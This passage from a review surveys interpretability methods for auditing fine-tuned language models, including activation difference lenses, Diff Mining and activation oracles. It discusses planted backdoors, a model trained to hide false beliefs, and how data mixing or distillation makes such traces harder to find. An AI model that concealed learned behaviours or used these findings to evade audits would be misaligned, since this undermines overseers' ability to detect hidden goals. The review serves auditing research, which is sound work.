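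The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base. Other agents had no readings but received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. A second language model, which was given the truth, graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
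| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is a low standard. For a false-fact model, the agent had to identify only the general topic, such as cake baking, and none of the false claims. For the models that gave bad advice, identifying either the subject or that the advice was bad was enough. The agent usually identified the topic of the training data, but much less often what the model had learned from them.

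The paper reports that the readings made the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio is very imprecise because it depends on the 1% in the last row. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% probably represents one or two of the 165 individual runs. Agents limited to chat did best on the word-guessing models, whose replies openly stated that they were playing such a game.

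The team also tried subtracting the pre-trained model's activations instead of those of the chat model each organism was made from, so the difference included everything that chat training had changed. On ten false-fact models, the agent did about as well as before, so the narrow fine-tuning evidently changed this average much more than all the earlier chat training did.

### Overfitting as the explanation

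Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant difference is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always encoding "baking", even when nothing in the text so far is about baking. They tested this with the narrow form of patching described earlier, replacing only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model. Suppose δ is (2, 0), the fine-tuned activation is (5, 3) and the base activation is (1, 4). The patched activation is then (1, 3), because only the first coordinate lies along δ.

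If the explanation is right, this edit should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The team tested this on three small models fine-tuned on false facts. All three got worse on the fine-tuning documents, and the Qwen and Llama models got better on ordinary web text. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but by about as much as after control edits. The control edits used differences between pairs of the base model's activations, which are more likely than random vectors to lie along directions the model uses.

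The edit shows that the model uses this constant encoding when it predicts the documents. It also suggests that broad training would look different because a chat assistant learns from conversations on thousands of subjects, so no single topic is worth encoding all the time. The team found little or no trace after chat training, and weaker but partly detectable traces in models adapted to a specialist field. The 91% success rate on narrowly trained models therefore doesn't indicate how well the method would reveal what a general assistant had learned.

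The same reasoning suggests mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web pages. Adding one web page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of pages and documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But the smallest addition also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well, so it is hard to say how much of the weakening in that model came from hiding the facts and how much from preventing the model from learning them. The loss in learning was smaller in the other two models.

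### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. They use logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For token v in a given context, they compute

Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

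At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web passages, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank every token by how many of the 30,000 lists contain it. The method doesn't need activations, but both models must split text into the same tokens.

Logits can reveal a change that rarely appears in the model's writing. If a token's logit rises by 3 and the others stay the same, its odds increase about twentyfold, so a probability of 1 in 100,000 would become about 1 in 5,000. Someone reading samples would still rarely see the token, but it could appear near the top of many lists of tokens ranked by logit increase.

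This makes the method less dependent on a strong constant signal. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on models whose fine-tuning data contained up to twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. The method found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and the agent wrote better descriptions from its lists. So when mixing in unrelated text makes the Activation Difference Lens fail, other traces of the training can remain.

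A single ranked list may mix several topics. To separate them, the team puts the logit increases in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximates it as M ≈ WH, where W and H have no negative entries. Each row of H is a topic, and W gives the weight of each topic in each context. They applied this to a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third consisted mostly of word fragments in capitals, evidently from the headings of the synthetic documents. A trace can therefore come from the format of the training data rather than its content.

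They also tested Diff Mining on a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers had to work out what the model had learned. The model had 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that include chocolate. It had then been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Eight of the 21 highest-ranked tokens were versions of "AI", which points to the beliefs' common theme.

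The readings also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual passages produced names of colours, which fit a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word.

The paper's summary figure, "more than one third of the biases", is generous. An auditor who sees "chocolate" knows that chocolate matters somehow, but still has to discover that the belief is about recipes and reward models. Some matches, such as "math" and "JavaScript", are words that many kinds of fine-tuning might favour. Matching tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model against the same 52 beliefs would show how many matches to expect by chance.

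### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether the text is positive, and a few placeholder tokens. At an early layer, they add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

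h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the formula adds (6, 8). The rescaling lets the oracle handle vectors from different layers and differences between two models. But it discards the length of v, so a tiny difference is added at the same strength as a large one. An analyst should check separately that the two models' activations differ enough to be worth interpreting.

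The oracle is trained on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of ten hours on a single high-end processor. Like a frozen probe, the oracle is trained only on activations from the original model and then applied to fine-tuned versions.

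On the word-guessing models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its advantage was smaller (59% against 52%) on another group of models, which followed hidden instructions in encoded text. It matched or beat the best method that didn't use internals on two of the three kinds of secret tested. The team wrote two questions for each task and used a separate validation set to pick the better one.

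For six models trained on bad advice, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. It did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, with an average grade of 2 out of 5. A higher grade may not have been possible, because half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and most of the models behaved well on subjects unrelated to the bad advice.

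An oracle can miss much of what a model has learned. In another experiment, the team taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food or sport, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with roughly 5% without oracle training. The fine-tuned models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so asking a model directly can work much better when it isn't hiding anything.

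Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express doubt. An oracle is also about as expressive as a probe can be, so a correct answer is evidence that the information is present in the activations, but not that it is easy to extract or that the model uses it. The answer also doesn't provide a direction in activation space to edit, so testing whether the model uses the information requires a further step, such as training an ordinary probe for the property the oracle named.

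### One behaviour, seven ways of training it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much these methods' scores depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model learned one of three behaviours: stating eight false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

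Three of the training methods were training on synthetic documents, training on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The team applied each to a finished chat model, once with only the relevant data and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

The seventh method was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the team could repeat the original preference-training stage with small changes. Fewer than 2.5% of roughly 378,000 pairs of answers favoured the planted behaviour. The model therefore learned the behaviour alongside everything else this stage teaches, as it might learn an accidental bias.

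A model that shows a behaviour more often might be easier to read for that reason alone. To prevent this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They measured this on 435 new prompts that gave the model an opportunity to show the behaviour. These are the figures for the OLMo models in the main comparison:

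| Behaviour | Before training | After training, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

The match is close for submarines but looser for Italian food, where one model shows the preference more than 1.5 times as often as another. Some of that gap may be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On unrelated prompts, the models in the main comparison almost never showed the planted behaviour. The team left out the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, because an investigator could often guess how the OLMo versions had been trained to behave from their ordinary answers.

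They then tried four reading methods, which by default used differences between each model and the one it came from:

- An activation oracle described the difference, and a language model that did not know the behaviour guessed it from the description.
- Another such investigator compared steered and unsteered answers.
- The logit lens turned the average difference into tokens, and a judge who knew the behaviour measured how much probability went to relevant ones.
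- The Jacobian lens did the same after a correction for the layers that follow.

The logit lens decodes a vector from the middle of a model into output tokens as if the vector had come from the final layer. The Jacobian lens addresses this weakness by first multiplying the vector by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. For example, if J maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), the Jacobian lens decodes (0, 1), while the logit lens decodes (1, 0).

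Models that showed the same behaviour at about the same rate got very different scores. Models given the realistic preference training usually scored lowest or second-lowest with the oracle and with steering, though the Italian-food version scored comparatively well with the logit lens. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed between behaviours, between reading methods, and between OLMo and Gemma. A training method that made one behaviour easy to read could make another hard to read.

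Changing only the source of the training data also mattered. The team made a second set of submarine models from fully synthetic data instead of adapted existing conversations, and these were generally harder to read when they showed the behaviour at the same rate. By contrast, training the OLMo baking models three times on the same data in different orders changed the scores little. That suggests the differences between training methods aren't just luck, but the baking models were already hard to read, so their scores had less room to vary.

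### Why distilled models were harder to read

The sharpest drop came from distillation. The team used each of the trained models as a teacher, collected its answers, and trained a student from the other model family on them. (Subliminal learning, the source of the cat preference, could otherwise have affected the results when teacher and student shared a base.) They made 96 students in all, including some taught by models that were merely prompted to show the behaviour. The next table gives the share of guesses based on the oracle that were right:

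| Models | Correct |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, realistic preference training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from the trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained with DPO, including the realistic version | 5.6% |

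Szablewski and colleagues report results from the better of two layers for every model, so the absolute figures are probably a little too high, but this affects both groups. The researchers suggest that the reading methods are partly detecting the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning data. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers instead, so it can acquire the preference for Italian food without the style of the text used to train the teacher.

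This is plausible but untested. It would fit the capital letters from document headings that Diff Mining found in the model trained on baking and Python facts. One could test it by rewriting the original training data in the base model's own style and training directly on the result. If models trained this way were as hard to read as the distilled ones, style would be the likely reason.

### Whether unrelated data hides the traces

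Szablewski and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated data into the training data had a different effect from the one seen in the earlier false-fact models. They compared oracle scores for eight pairs of OLMo models, in which one model of each pair was trained with an equal amount of unrelated data added. Mixing lowered the score substantially in two pairs, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to be lower after mixing, though many of the results were too weak to use. Steering produced too few usable results to tell whether mixing had an effect.

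The two studies tested different things. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents fixed and added web pages, so mixing could weaken both the trace and the learning. Szablewski and colleagues instead kept the behaviour about equally strong, which sometimes meant giving the mixed model more relevant examples. For the OLMo baking model trained with DPO, the mixed version used about 6,750 relevant examples and the unmixed version about 2,690. The extra examples could have restored any trace that mixing had diluted.

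The earlier result also used tokens and steering from an average difference, while the eight comparisons used an oracle. The newer study's unrelated data for conversations and preference training contained many duplicates (about 36% of the original collection), so it was less varied than intended.

Adding unrelated data probably weakens the constant difference that the Activation Difference Lens detects, but it doesn't reliably make a model harder to read by other methods when the behaviour is equally strong. Adding web pages is therefore not enough to ensure that a test is difficult and realistic.

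### What a good test now requires

A method may succeed on one set of model organisms because of how they were trained. A convincing test would plant several behaviours, use several training methods and more than one base model for each, and include distilled models. It would also report how often each model shows the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. But Szablewski and colleagues point out that this benchmark doesn't control for how strongly the models express their behaviours, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of a more visible behaviour.

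The test also needs a strong baseline that has no access to the model's internals, because reading activations may be unnecessary if good questioning finds the behaviour. Fifty prompts from an unaided agent is a weak baseline. In *AuditBench*, the most effective tools for an auditing agent used other models to generate varied prompts for the suspect model.

Another problem with comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base is that any difference might come from the subject of the training data rather than the behaviour of interest. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, address this with matched control models. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One backdoor made the model mention whales whenever the prompt contained a particular string. They trained each control model on the same prompts, including the string,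 but with normal answers.

The control models showed that two results had not detected the backdoor. In one, the difference between the backdoored model and its base pointed to refusal words, which suggested that the backdoor affected refusals. In the other, a comparison of weights ranked the secret string near the top. A model that reads a strange string in many of its training prompts learns to register it, whether or not the string does anything.

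Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran the main methods on the same models and scored each by the rank of a word such as "whale" in its output. On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens both rely on traces in ordinary text, and fine-tuning can be designed to leave few of them. The score is useful for comparing methods but not for measuring detection, since an auditor would not know which word to look for.

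Even a careful set of planted behaviours might not resemble the accidental effects of fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) warns that organisms made in a laboratory may be easier to separate from normal models than behaviour that arises in the wild. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, offer an alternative that starts with existing models. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public site and gave each one, and its base, 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks. A language model graded how far each answer complied with a harmful request, from 1 to 5. For each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime, the target is then

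change = average grade after fine-tuning − average grade before

If the average for one category rises from 1.8 to 2.6 after fine-tuning, the change is +0.8, meaning that the model has become more willing to help with harmful requests of that kind, whether or not anyone intended it. Yoshida and colleagues trained small add-on modules to make a fine-tuned model report such changes in words, and the ability carried over to new models and new categories. The same 213 models could also be used to test oracles or Diff Mining. But the answers depend on the quality of the benchmarks and the grader, and the approach can't test whether a method finds a change that nobody thought to measure.

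### Without the base model

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining need a second model to compare against. Oracles and lenses can read a fine-tuned model's activations alone, but Szablewski and colleagues found that, where the results were strong enough to compare, they generally did better with the differences from the base model's activations. Access to the base model also changed which models seemed hard to read. For the Italian-food models, oracle scores varied widely between training methods with differences but were roughly constant without them. Rankings of methods or models from tests with a base model may therefore not hold for an auditor who lacks one.

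The oracle also depends on the original model in another way. In all their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues built the oracle from the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study. An auditor without that model would have to build the oracle from the suspect model, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. If the suspect model had learned to conceal something, the oracle might start out with the same tendency.

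When the base model is missing, an earlier version, such as the pre-trained model, can partly substitute for it. This was good enough for finding false facts from narrow fine-tuning. But the difference between the earlier version and the fine-tuned model covers several stages of training, and the analyst can't tell which stage produced a given change.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes chat models that behaved differently from their pre-trained versions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The Llama 2 models did not show this difference, so it was not a general effect of chat training. However, the comparison could not show whether a developer had added the behaviour deliberately.
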